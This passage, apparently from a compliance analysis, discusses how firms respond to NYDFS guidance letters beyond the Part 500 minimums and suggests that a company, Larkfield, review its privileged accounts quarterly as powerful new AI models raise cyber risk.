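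The letters create no new duties, and some of their recommendations go beyond Part 500's minimum requirements, but NYDFS can still ask how a firm considered them. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such questions in examinations and enforcement, and Sidley links each main recommendation to a section that already binds firms. Data Protection Report advises firms to record which measures they adopted and why, because a refusal is harder to defend without documented reasons.

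For Larkfield, the obvious response is an extra review of the registry administrators and any service account that can change other accounts, but how often to repeat it is less clear. In September, NYDFS again named powerful new AI models as a possible reason to update risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Data Protection Report expects the heightened threat to become normal as developers release more models. If so, Larkfield would do better to review its privileged accounts every three months than to hold a special review after each release.
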